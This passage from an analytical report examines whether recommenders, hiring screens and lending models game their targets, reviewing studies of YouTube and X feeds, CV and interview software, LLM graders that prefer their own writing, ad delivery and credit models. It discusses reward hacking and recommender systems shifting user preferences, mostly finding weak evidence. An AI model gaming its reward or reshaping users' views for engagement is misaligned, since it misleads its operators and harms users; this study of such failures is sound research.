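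Such events made up 0.01 per cent of video visits and involved 3 per cent of participants. Without the subscription conditions, the figures rise to 0.07 per cent of visits and 5.4 per cent of participants. Just 0.6 per cent of participants accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on extremist channels. The viewers tended to have expressed hostility towards women or Black people in surveys two years earlier. YouTube did offer them similar videos, as 47.9 per cent of the recommendations on the page of an alternative channel's video led to more videos from such channels.

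Chen and colleagues treat their count of rabbit holes as a lower bound. The study began after YouTube started demoting borderline videos in 2019, and by then recommendations might already have drawn in the people most likely to respond to them. The count also excludes subscribers, including any who subscribed because of an earlier recommendation.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) uses a different design, comparing what the recommender offers with what people choose. The study took 125 viewing histories, 93 of them from the group with the most far-right viewing. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from it. One account then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched, while the other three followed recommendations. Of these three, one chose the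 top recommendation beside each video, one chose a random recommendation beside the video, and one chose a random recommendation from the homepage.

On average, the accounts that followed recommendations saw less partisan videos than the real users had chosen, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. In another experiment, when accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video lost nearly all their far-right content within about 30 videos, though the homepage took longer. Such a quick change doesn't fit a recommender that had learned to benefit from encouraging extreme tastes.

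However, Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat the difference between what a person watched and what the recommender would have supplied as the person's own preference. If YouTube had fostered that preference a year earlier, they would still attribute it to the viewer.

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues found a stronger push from recommendations in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, published in December 2023. They trained 100,000 automated browsers, each on 100 videos of one political slant, then had them follow a trail of recommendations. For browsers trained on very right-wing videos, the top homepage recommendation was also very right-wing 65.5 per cent of the time, and the equivalent figure on the left was 58 per cent. Recommendations became slightly more extreme further along the trail, but the researchers judged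 the increase too small to matter. The share from channels that promote conspiracy theories or extremism also grew but never exceeded 2.5 per cent, though about a third of the browsers were shown at least one such recommendation.

An earlier version of the study, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), concluded that recommendations led users to "increasingly radical content". The published version reports no meaningful increase in extremity, so descriptions of the audit can differ depending on which version people cite.

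The audits conflict less than their titles suggest. A right-wing viewer can receive mostly right-wing recommendations and still choose more partisan videos than the recommender offers. A tiny share of recommendations can still reach many people if each person sees hundreds of recommendations. But all the audits measured what people or bots saw, not whether recommendations changed anyone's views.

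In *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) tested whether slanted recommendations change people's political attitudes. They built a website resembling YouTube with real videos about gun control and the minimum wage, and randomly gave people either balanced recommendations or ones that mostly matched the slant of the last video. Across three experiments with 7,851 people, the slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but barely affected their political attitudes. Each person watched at most five videos in one session, so the experiments can't rule out slower effects or effects on a susceptible minority.

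### Turning the feed off on Facebook, and on at X

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to the summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the change substantially altered the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. Related studies of Meta's platforms also found no effect on attitudes, although people's feeds contained a lot of like-minded content.

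Critics have questioned how far to trust research that depends on a platform's cooperation. Platforms can also change their algorithms during a study without telling the researchers. A more basic problem, which Gauthier and colleagues emphasise, is that switching off a feed tests only whether its effects are reversible. Someone whose views changed over years of using the ranked feed might keep those views and keep following the accounts that helped change them.

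In the summer of 2023, researchers ran an experiment on X to test the effects of switching its feed algorithm on and of switching it off. They paid active American users to stay on either the "For you" feed, which the algorithm ranks, or the chronological "Following" feed. They assigned the feeds at random, for seven weeks on average, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the evidence on switching the algorithm on comes from 1,206 people.

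| Difference from those who kept their old feed, in percentage points | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
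| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |

All the differences from switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of those from switching it off are. The 4.7-point shift is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.7 to 8.7 points. The lack of a reversal is better established because the group that might have shown one was three times as large. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side.

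Newly followed accounts may explain the asymmetry, because their posts would stay in a user's feed after the algorithm was turned off. Conservative posts were about 20 per cent more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts 3 per cent more common. Posts by political activists were 27 per cent more common, while posts by news organisations were 58 per cent less common. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists. The researchers found that a purely chronological feed for these people would contain 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

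This could also explain why the Facebook experiment found no change in attitudes, although it doesn't show that Facebook's feed had already changed anyone's views. People who choose a chronological feed may also respond differently from those who accept the default. Gauthier and colleagues found that differences in age, education and other recorded characteristics did not explain the asymmetry, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality.

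In a separate experiment published in 2025, independent researchers used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X, moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down. Gauthier and colleagues report that this affected how people felt about the other party, which switching the whole algorithm on or off had not done. The results are compatible because the ranked feed changes many kinds of content at once, including entertainment, while the extension targeted the posts most likely to cause hostility. The extension experiment supports the view that the order of posts can influence feelings, but it doesn't show what X's own system had learned to do, because the researchers chose the order.

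### Whether the change pays, and whether the system chose it

There is much less evidence that changing users raises their engagement. On X, the algorithmic feed increased a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions to the right, but the shift in opinion need not have caused the increase. The average post in that feed had nearly five times as many likes as the average post in the chronological feed, and entertainment accounts were more common, so people might well have used X more even if their opinions had not changed.

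Newly followed accounts are a more plausible source of lasting engagement than new opinions about Ukraine. If the feed introduces people to accounts they enjoy, they have more reason to come back. Engagement fell only slightly, and not significantly, among people who switched the algorithm off, which is what we would expect if the accounts they already followed kept them interested. This is weak evidence, because the same result could occur if the ranking had never made much difference to them. The lasting rise in use after the bedtime campaign on a Chinese short-video platform is also ambiguous, because Luo and colleagues thought the recommender had learned more about people's existing tastes.

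None of the field studies shows that a recommender learned to change its users because doing so raised engagement. Showing this under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition would require evidence that the feed would have behaved differently if it had been unable to influence preferences. X's tilt towards conservative posts may instead have arisen because such posts attracted more immediate reactions, or because people at the company made choices that favoured them. Gauthier and colleagues note that their results may depend on the preferences of the platform's owner.

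X does openly reward one lasting change in its users, which is following more accounts. Its August 2026 code, three years newer than the experiment, gives a predicted follow eight times the weight of a predicted like, so it favours posts that are likely to lead to new follows. X's staff chose that weight and presumably wanted people to follow more accounts, so a system that increases follows is not exploiting a loophole. A resulting shift in political opinion would be a side effect.

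Tampering requires a long horizon, and the production systems that use reinforcement learning, where one would most expect tampering, often lack one. Pinterest's ad agent and Kuaishou's OneRec-V2 are examples. This may be changing, since Carroll and colleagues in 2022 described training for long-term engagement as a growing trend. A/B tests also create a horizon, equal to the length of the test. A two-week test can't reward a feed for tastes that take a year to form, but it can reward a version that gets people to follow ten new accounts in the first few days.

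## Do hiring screens game their targets?

An optimiser gets much slower feedback in hiring than in a social media feed. Most of the failures cited as reward hacking in hiring come from models that were fitted once to old records and not optimised further.

### Amazon's abandoned CV tool

The most cited case is a CV-rating tool that Amazon built and then abandoned. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, described it for Reuters based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. In 2014, Amazon began work on software to rate candidates from one to five stars. A team in Edinburgh made 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained each one to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. These CVs came from ten years of applications, most of them from men.

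By 2015 the company had noticed that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down CVs that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to skills such as programming, which nearly all the technical applicants listed, but favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which male engineers used more often.

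Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Dastin's sources said that recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but had not relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. It is therefore unclear whether the tool kept anyone from being hired.

Finding the best people is a different goal from matching old CVs, so the case meets the first of the four tests. It arguably also meets the third, because the sources said the tool often recommended unqualified people and its results were almost random. But there is no report that its score rose while its recommendations got worse. Near-random results are evidence against reward hacking, which requires an optimiser that is good at raising its score.

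The fault in Amazon's models lay in the records used to train them, although one detail resembles reward hacking. Amazon's engineers made the models neutral to the offending terms, but the sources said the models could still sort people in other discriminatory ways, just as an optimiser that loses one loophole may find another. Amazon's models would have these other ways because many words in a CV correlate with the applicant's sex, and a model that closely fits male-dominated records will use whichever of those words remain. Better records could have corrected this without any change to the training method.

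### Bookshelves, glasses and answers in German

Some hiring software responds to cues that have no obvious connection with the job. In 2021, journalists at Bayerischer Rundfunk, Bavaria's public broadcaster, tested software from the Munich company Retorio that rates applicants' personalities from video interviews. The broadcaster's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) describes how they made several hundred clips, changing only one factor at a time. An actress gave the same answers in the same style in different outfits, and video producers altered recordings of a varied group of other people.

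The software scores five personality traits that psychologists often use, including conscientiousness and neuroticism. According to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*, it rated the actress less conscientious when she wore glasses and much less neurotic when she wore a headscarf. Adding a bookshelf or a picture to the background made another participant score much higher on conscientiousness. Darkening a Black woman's video lowered her agreeableness score and raised her neuroticism score. Changing the sound made little difference, although the software supposedly analyses speech too.

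This is good evidence that the scores depend on something besides character. Putting on glasses can't have made the actress less conscientious, so at least one of her scores was wrong. The result is much weaker evidence about hiring, because the journalists had no data on anyone's job performance. Scores with errors like these can still predict job performance better than chance. Among real applicants, a bookshelf might even correlate with conscientiousness. A model that used it would then predict somewhat better, but it would also be easy to fool.

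Retorio replied that such factors also count in a normal job interview. This suggests its score reflects the impression an applicant makes, which would be the wrong target for an employer who wants to know how the person will work. Retorio's co-founder also described the product as an aid, not an automatic filter.

A second test from the same year is harder to dismiss. For MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found*, a reporter applied for an invented office job through two commercial products. One product, Curious Thing, rated her English at 8.5 out of 9 after an ordinary interview. She then answered every question by reading aloud from the German Wikipedia entry on psychometrics, and it gave her 6 out of 9. The other product, MyInterview, transcribed the German as English nonsense and rated her a 73 per cent match for the job, in the top half of the applicants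 the reporters had asked to apply. A psychologist working with MyInterview said that the software had inferred her personality from her voice.

Whether someone is speaking English is easy to check, so the gap between score and goal is clear here. But the test involved one applicant doing something real applicants don't do, and Curious Thing's co-founder said it was the first time the system had been tested in German. The journalists found and exploited the gap themselves, and neither investigation found an optimiser doing so.

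### Four million decisions by one vendor

The pymetrics records that Bommasani and colleagues obtained are much closer to ordinary hiring. They cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions. On average, pymetrics's models recommended 58.2 per cent of the applicants for a position.

American regulators compare each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group. A ratio below 0.8 is a sign of "adverse impact" if the difference is also statistically significant. For example, if a model recommends 60 per cent of White applicants and 45 per cent of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75. Across all positions, pymetrics's models recommended 58.3 per cent of White applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, and all the ratios were well above 0.8. The results were different when the researchers examined each position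 separately.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |

If the screens for those positions had recommended applicants of every race at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward. The true numbers are probably higher, because only about 40 per cent of applicants reported their race and the researchers left out positions where too few did.

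These disparities arose even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model before releasing it. Outside researchers paid by the company had inspected seven of its models and confirmed that training constrained them to avoid adverse impact. A developer that searches for models until they pass a fairness check may end up with models that pass on the data used for the check but fail on real applicants, which would be closer to reward hacking than anything in the Amazon case. The same thing would happen, however, if applicants differed from the people in the vendor's database. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed its models, so they can't separate the two explanations with their data.

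The researchers also found that the same people were rejected repeatedly. Of those who applied to four positions, 10 per cent received no recommendation. If each application had independently faced the average rejection rate of 41.8 per cent, the figure would have been about 3 per cent. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent received none. Rejections repeat partly because pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so one set of results can count against someone at several companies. In 42 cases, different employers were using the same model.

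For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to large American companies. Repeated rejection was no more common than it would be if the companies had decided independently. This comparison is limited because the researchers designed the invented applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ more, so employers who judged them separately and well would often reject the same weak ones.

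Nobody knows whether the people pymetrics kept rejecting were weak applicants. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, or of how well the models picked people who suited the job. A simulation gives some reason to doubt that those rejected were weak. When the researchers had pymetrics score a random sample of 939 applicants with 495 of its models, even the least successful person was recommended by 52 of the models. Being similar to one firm's current staff is evidently different from being similar to another's. But the third test remains unmet, and the second and fourth are also unmet because the models did not adjust themselves to raise any score after release.

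### Language models that choose their own writing

Employers have also begun to use language models to compare CVs, and many applicants now use them to help write CVs. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested what happens when the same model does both. They took 2,245 CVs that people had posted on a CV-building website before such tools were common. They had each language model write a new summary for the top of every CV, based on the rest of the document. They then gave the model both its own summary and the human one, in random order, and asked it to choose the stronger.

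The researchers define bias as the probability that the model chooses its own version minus the probability that it chooses the other. After they adjusted for features of the text such as length, tone and vocabulary, the bias of the five largest models ranged from 67 to 82 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a bias of 82 per cent, which is equivalent to choosing its own summary 91 times in 100.

The models' preference for their own summaries may be partly justified, since counting long words and pronouns can't capture everything that makes a summary clear. To check, the researchers asked 18 people to judge a sample of the summary pairs. The three models they examined tended to choose their own summaries even when the human judges thought the applicant's was better.

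When GPT-4o had to choose between its own summaries and DeepSeek-V3's, it favoured DeepSeek's. That looks more like a preference for a certain polished style, which GPT-4o's own writing shares, than like recognition of its own work, so "self-preference" may not be quite the right term.

In simulated shortlists, five people each submitted two versions of a CV for four interview places. The model's version was 23 to 60 per cent more likely to get a place than the other, depending on the occupation, and the gaps were largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

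Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced its bias from 82 to 61 per cent. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote reduced it to 30 per cent, but replacing the small models' votes with coin tosses would still have reduced it to 41 per cent, because random votes dilute any preference, good or bad. The bias figure therefore doesn't show whether the panel still recognised better candidates, which an employer would want to know.

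Xu and colleagues worked entirely offline, with models mostly from 2024 that saw only the CV summary and no job description, so their results don't show how often the bias decides who gets a real interview. Nothing in their experiment learned to exploit the bias either. They found a flaw in a grader, which would matter a great deal if an optimiser were rewarded by that grader. In hiring, the people with a reason to exploit the flaw are applicants choosing which tool to write with.

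*Better Together* (2025) reports tests of a different kind of tool in live recruitment. An AI interviewer asked applicants a set series of questions with follow-ups, then wrote a report on their skills for the recruiter. Recruiters who saw these reports chose candidates with weaker CV scores and stronger AI-assessed skills than recruiters who didn't see them did. That result alone doesn't show that the reports were right, because people who see ratings will tend to choose highly rated candidates. Only about a quarter of the applicants invited to the 30-to-40-minute interview completed it.

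### Who gets to see the job

Job advertising is the part of hiring where an optimiser works continuously on live feedback. Each time someone opens a page, the platform holds an auction among the advertisements that could appear there. The outcome depends on what advertisers will pay and the predicted chance that this person will respond. The advertiser sets a budget and an audience, and the system tries to get views or clicks as cheaply as possible.

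The best-known study, published by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker in 2019, followed an advertisement for careers in science and technology that was explicitly meant to reach men and women alike. Fewer women than men saw it. Women who saw it were at least as likely as men to click, so a lack of interest among women does not explain the gap. Other advertisers pay more to reach young women, so a system that tries to get the most views for its budget shows the advertisement more often to men. Xu and colleagues cite the study among the evidence that algorithms used in hiring can disadvantage particular groups.

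Predictions about clicks can skew delivery too. Also in 2019, Muhammad Ali and colleagues bought job advertisements on Facebook with identical audience settings. Advertisements for timber industry jobs reached an audience about 90 per cent male, while those for supermarket cashiers reached one about 85 per cent female. Such a skew might reflect differences in who is qualified, so in 2021 Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann compared pairs of jobs with similar requirements, such as delivering pizza and delivering groceries, at companies whose staff differed in their balance of men and women. Facebook's delivery still reflected the difference in staff, but LinkedIn's did not.

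The science careers advertisement is the hiring case that comes closest to passing the four tests. The advertiser wanted equal reach as well as cheap views, and the shortfall in reach can be measured without relying on price, by counting who saw the advertisement. The shortfall arose because the optimiser used a price difference unrelated to the job, rather like the boat's use of reappearing targets. It is less certain that the case passes the second test, because the researchers saw where the money went but not how far the optimisation had lowered the cost.

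It is harder to say whose goal was not met. The platform agreed to deliver views cheaply and did so. The advertiser wanted equal reach, but the system was not instructed to provide it. If an employer wanted only a good supply of applicants, the optimiser would have done its job, and showing the advertisement to fewer women would be a side effect. None of these studies tracked who was hired, so it is also unknown whether the skew gave employers worse staff.

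### Experiments in which the software did well

The largest field experiments mostly suggest that the people hiring software favours turn out better than those recruiters would have chosen. If the software often gamed its targets, the people it favoured should turn out worse.

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The recruitment firm randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The direct comparison of AI with human interviewers uses 53,660 of these applications, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment. In every group, human recruiters made the decision after reviewing the interview and a standardised test.

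Recruiters made offers to 9.73 per cent of the people interviewed by AI and 8.70 per cent of those interviewed by a person, a relative increase of 12 per cent. They also gave the AI's interviewees higher interview scores. The share of applicants who started work rose by 18 per cent, and the share still employed a month later rose by 17 per cent. If the extra offers had gone to unsuitable people, for instance because the AI's smooth questioning made weak applicants sound better than they were, employment after a month should have risen by less than offers did. The firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse on both offers and retention.

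A month is a short time to stay in a job, but Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms* also reports that the workers hired were no less productive. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm after the study was completed. The more important limit is that the AI only gathered information, so the experiment can't show what happens when software rejects applicants.

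For *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), Avery, Ip and colleagues had professional recruiters and a leading commercial AI tool score the same 1,019 recorded or live interviews for US technology jobs, then looked up the applicants' careers on LinkedIn a year later. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting whether applicants had found a job and how senior it was. The share of women was also over 10 percentage points higher in shortlists drawn from the AI's scores.

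The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and a candidate's first answer tended to influence how they marked all the later ones. Any fair judgement of hiring software has to compare it with interviewers who make these errors, because software can be better than a tired interviewer without being very good.

This study comes closer than most to an independent measure of success, because LinkedIn has career records for people whether or not this employer hired them. But it measures careers in general, not performance in the job people applied for. The measure may also not be fully independent, because most of the largest American companies use this vendor's tool. If some of them scored the same applicants, a high score could have helped cause the success it appeared to predict, much as poor results on the pymetrics games could count against an applicant at one employer after another.

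The accuracy figures cover only the applicants the tool scored, so an employer relying on them would not notice those who dropped out because of the interview format. Asking applicants to record answers on their own reduced the number who continued by about 53 per cent compared with no interview, while a live online interview reduced it by 20 per cent. Those who dropped out included some of the best-qualified applicants, and women dropped out more often than men.

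### Why data on job performance is so rare

The main obstacle to knowing whether hiring screens game their targets is selective labels, because a screen removes most of the people whose job performance would show whether it was right. Among the people hired, a valuable score can look useless because they all scored well, while a worthless score can look good if managers saw the scores and rated their new staff accordingly. Outsiders have even less evidence. Reporters who test a product with an actress have no later job performance to check, and New York City's audit law covers selection rates rather than job performance.

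The best way around the problem is to let a model's decisions override recruiters' for a random share of applicants and track the outcomes. Bo Cowgill did this at a company hiring for white-collar jobs (*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, 2020). Candidates the model chose were 14 per cent more likely to pass their interviews and receive an offer, 18 per cent more likely to accept one, and more productive on the job. The model had learned from the company's past decisions, as Amazon's had. Cowgill argues that such a model can choose better than the recruiters it learned from if their decisions were inconsistent enough, because when recruiters sometimes let an unusual candidate through, the data show how that candidate did.

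Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman looked for a way to create such records deliberately. Avery and colleagues describe how the three used a company's past applications to simulate which people different CV-screening algorithms would have chosen for interview, and found that the algorithms picked candidates who were more likely to receive a job offer than those the recruiters had picked. One algorithm gave extra credit to kinds of applicant the company knew little about, so that it would learn from interviewing them. An interview takes a few hours, a far smaller commitment than hiring someone at random. But even this study measures success by an employer's decision to make an offer, not by how well anyone did the job.

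## Do lending models game their targets?

Most lenders want to make money on their loans, a simpler goal than an employer's or a social media company's. A credit model can serve that goal as intended and still approve loans that leave borrowers worse off.

### The lender's cut-off and the borrower's

Suppose a loan earns the lender 200 if the borrower repays it and loses 600 if the borrower defaults. If p is the probability of default, the expected profit is

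200(1 − p) − 600p = 200 − 800p,

which is positive as long as p is below 25 per cent. Now suppose the lender introduces late fees and recovers 100 in fees from each borrower who defaults. Its loss on a default falls to 500, the expected profit becomes 200 − 700p, and it can profitably lend to anyone whose p is below about 29 per cent.

Borrowers have a break-even point too. Suppose the loan is worth 150 to someone who repays it, and a default costs the borrower 500 in debt collection and a damaged credit record. The loan benefits the borrower on average only if p is below 23 per cent. The late fees raise the cost of default to 600, which lowers that limit to 20 per cent.

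| | Lender expects a profit if p is below | Borrower expects to gain if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| No late fees | 25% | 23% |
| 100 in fees from each defaulter | 29% | 20% |

With the fees, the range of loans that suit the lender but not the borrower widens from about 2 percentage points to about 9. The model's predictions are the same in both rows and may be perfectly accurate. If the lender wants only profit, the harm to these borrowers is a side effect, and the case fails the first of the four tests. To count as reward hacking, a lending case would have to fall short on something that the lender, or whoever finances it, wanted.

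### Default models in the subprime boom

Investors in American subprime mortgages, which are home loans to riskier borrowers, suffered such a shortfall. They had bought the loans through securitisation, in which a lender sells its loans and the buyers bear most of the later losses. They used statistical models to predict how many loans would default, and the predictions were badly wrong.

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, trace part of the models' error to the information lenders chose to collect. Investors saw "hard" information, such as a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. A lender who interviews an applicant can also learn "soft" information, such as that the applicant may soon lose a job or that an appraiser has inflated the price of the house. Collecting soft information takes time, and investors won't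 pay more for a loan because of it, since they can't verify it. A lender that expects to sell its loans therefore has little reason to collect it.

Lenders securitised about 35 per cent of subprime loans between 1997 and 2000, and about 70 per cent from 2001. Over the same years, interest rates came to depend much more on hard information. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3 per cent of the variation in rates in 1997 and almost 50 per cent in 2006.

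The researchers fitted a default model to loans issued between 1997 and 2000, using hard information and the terms of each loan, much as the rating agency S&P did. They then used it to predict which later loans would default within two years. It predicted that about 6 per cent of loans issued in 2004 would default, but 13.9 per cent did. Falling house prices can't explain that error, because the national index first dropped below its level of two years earlier in August 2007.

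Falling house prices explain some of the larger errors for 2005 and 2006. To find out how much, the researchers refitted the model each year on all earlier loans. They then added the change in house prices over the two years after each loan, which no forecaster could have known at the time.

| Defaults the model missed, in percentage points | Loans issued in 2005 | Loans issued in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
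| Model fitted to 1997–2000 loans | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Model refitted each year | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Refitted each year, with later house prices known | 4.9 | 6.1 |

The pattern of the errors supports their explanation. The model missed the most defaults among people with low credit scores and small deposits, for whom soft information matters most. From 2003, its errors were also larger for loans with little paperwork on the borrower's income and assets than for fully documented ones. When the researchers repeated the exercise within the early period, predicting defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, the average error was close to zero.

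### Was the model the optimiser, or the industry?

The default model kept applying relationships that had held in the late 1990s, and it did no searching of its own. Meanwhile, lenders changed which people got loans. The journal version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), puts more emphasis on the lenders' motives. Lenders had an incentive to issue loans that rated well on the characteristics investors saw, even if unreported characteristics pointed to a worse borrower.

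The case comes fairly close to passing the four tests if the lending industry counts as the optimiser and investors' wish for sound loans as the goal. Defaults measure the shortfall independently, and lenders' neglect of soft information plausibly caused part of it. It is less clear that the proxy rose. The average credit score of subprime borrowers, the best-known measure, went up from 611 in 1997 to 636 in 2006, but two other measures worsened, as loans grew relative to the value of the homes and the share with little documentation rose from about 25 to about 45 per cent.

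A bigger difficulty is that the lenders and the investors wanted different things. A lender that sold a bad loan at a good price had still met its own goal. The lenders were behaving strategically, like job applicants who copy words from a job advertisement into their CVs, since they supplied the information that somebody else's model scored. Alternatively, they may mostly have stopped doing work that nobody paid them for, rather than exploited the models.

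Default models can fail even without the private securitisation that Rajan and colleagues blame. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, tested predictions on American mortgages issued between 2004 and 2016. They used logistic regression, the traditional method in consumer credit, and a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Both could be very inaccurate on loans issued outside the years they were trained on, including after 2008, when private securitisation had almost vanished.

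Kiefer and Mayock argue that the link between what a lender knows at the start and what later happens to a household's finances changes with the economy. A model fitted in a boom reflects how people with a given credit score fare while house prices are rising. Training on loans from both good and bad years generally made the logistic models more stable but did little for the random forest. A sudden rise in unexpected defaults is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that anyone has gamed a credit model. Rajan and colleagues' case depends on where the errors fell and on the comparison with the late 1990s.

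### Loan examiners who followed their bonuses

A lender can also miss its goal by rewarding staff for the wrong thing. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021) studied a British company that makes small loans at an average interest rate of about 600 per cent a year. Examiners in its branches approve or reject first-time applicants but can't change the amount or the price. Their bonus rises with the number of loans they issue and falls with the number that default within the first few months. The company wants long-run profit, but 62 per cent of examiners leave within six months, so it would be hard to base their bonuses on long-run results.

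The study covers 45,507 applications to 254 examiners between 2012 and 2014. Branches assigned applicants to examiners by rotation, so the choice was effectively random among examiners with a suitable background. Some examiners were more lenient than others, so the researchers could estimate the profit from borderline applicants, who would get a loan from a lenient examiner but not from a strict one. If examiners chose for long-run profit, borderline applicants from every group should be equally profitable.

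Borderline immigrant applicants brought in nearly four times as much as borderline applicants born in Britain, a difference of £570. Older applicants brought in £347 more than younger ones, while men and women were about equal. The examiners had been turning away immigrants and older people who would have made the company money. The groups showed no statistically significant differences in early default, which determined the bonus. Immigrants and older people were more likely to default early than others who were equally profitable in the long run, perhaps because they had less cash to cover a bad month.

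Dobbie and colleagues then compared stricter examiners with algorithms. The second most lenient fifth of examiners rejected a share of applicants 8.5 percentage points higher than the most lenient fifth did. The researchers calculated what would have happened if other methods had chosen the same number of extra applicants to reject.

| Who chose the extra rejections | Early default rate, in percentage points | Long-run profit per applicant |
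|---|---|---|
| Examiners | −2.3 | −£29 |
| The credit score the company bought | −0.5 | +£9 |
| An algorithm trained on the outcome in the column | −4.8 | +£38 |

The examiners were fairly good at avoiding early defaults, but their choices produced less profit than rejecting people at random would have. The researchers estimate that letting the profit-trained algorithm make all the decisions would have raised profit by £55 per applicant, or 21 per cent. This assumes the algorithm's predictions are right for people who never borrowed, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

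On a generous reading, this case meets all four tests: the company wanted something other than few early defaults, stricter examiners had fewer early defaults, profit fell, and the bonus explains why. But the examiners did what the bonus rewarded, without finding a trick. The bonus undervalued some groups from the start, just as medical costs understated the illness of Black patients in the health-care algorithm. The problem here is a wrong target, followed by people instead of software, and a better target corrects it.

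Examiners with longer service did slightly better than newer ones at avoiding early defaults but relatively worse on long-run profit, which is more suggestive of reward hacking. They may have learned with practice to increase their bonuses at the company's expense. But length of service was not random, and examiners who stay may differ from those who leave, so this is only a hint.

### Does a loan that pays the lender help the borrower?

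The algorithm that corrected the examiners' mistakes was trained on long-run profit, a target that could be bad for borrowers. Much of the company's profit came from "top-ups", in which a customer in good standing borrows again up to the original amount. Top-ups explained more of the variation in long-run profit than repayment of the first loan did. A model trained on long-run profit will therefore tend to favour people who keep borrowing at about 600 per cent interest.

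Approving more immigrants and older people on this basis removes a bias against them, but it helps them only if the loans leave them better off. Dobbie and colleagues did not measure this, and they say the effects of high-cost credit on welfare are largely unknown. About 35 per cent of the first loans ended in default.

*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022), by Daniel Björkegren and colleagues, offers some direct evidence from Nigeria. The researchers worked with an instant phone-loan lender that approved some applicants at random, whatever their credit score. After about three months, people approved for loans reported substantially higher well-being. The researchers found no significant effect on income, spending or the ability to cope with shocks, and could rule out large short-term effects in either direction.

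This is evidence against the view that such loans usually trap people, at least within a few months. It doesn't show that choosing borrowers by predicted repayment selects those who benefit most. Someone with a steady wage may repay easily but hardly need the money, while a loan that keeps a market stall open may be riskier and worth far more to the borrower. A lender that says it exists to improve its customers' lives would have to measure that improvement separately from repayment.

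### Racial disparities and their causes

Some writers treat unequal lending outcomes as evidence of the same failure as reward hacking. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, draw on research into both and call the failure of proxy objectives in consumer credit "a repeatedly measured empirical regularity". The disparities are real, but the studies point to several causes, all of which can occur without an optimiser exploiting its score.

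Andreas Fuster and colleagues (2022) used American mortgage data to compare a traditional default model with a machine-learning one. The machine-learning model increased the disparities in credit outcomes between racial and ethnic groups, mainly because it could detect statistical relationships that the simpler model missed. If those relationships do predict default, the model is more accurate, and the disparity comes from differences in people's circumstances that a lender has recorded. This would not be reward hacking, because the model would score better by predicting default better, which is its target. A lender may still have good moral or legal reasons not to use such a model.

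Robert Bartlett and colleagues (2022) examined interest rates on mortgages for which federal guarantee programmes set the price of credit risk. Since the lender doesn't bear that risk, a higher chance of default can't justify its charging one borrower more than another. Algorithmic lenders still charged Black and Latino borrowers more, though on at least some loans the gap was smaller than at traditional lenders. This may be because lenders charge more where borrowers are less likely to shop around. A pricing model that learned to do this would be raising profit, as the lender intended.

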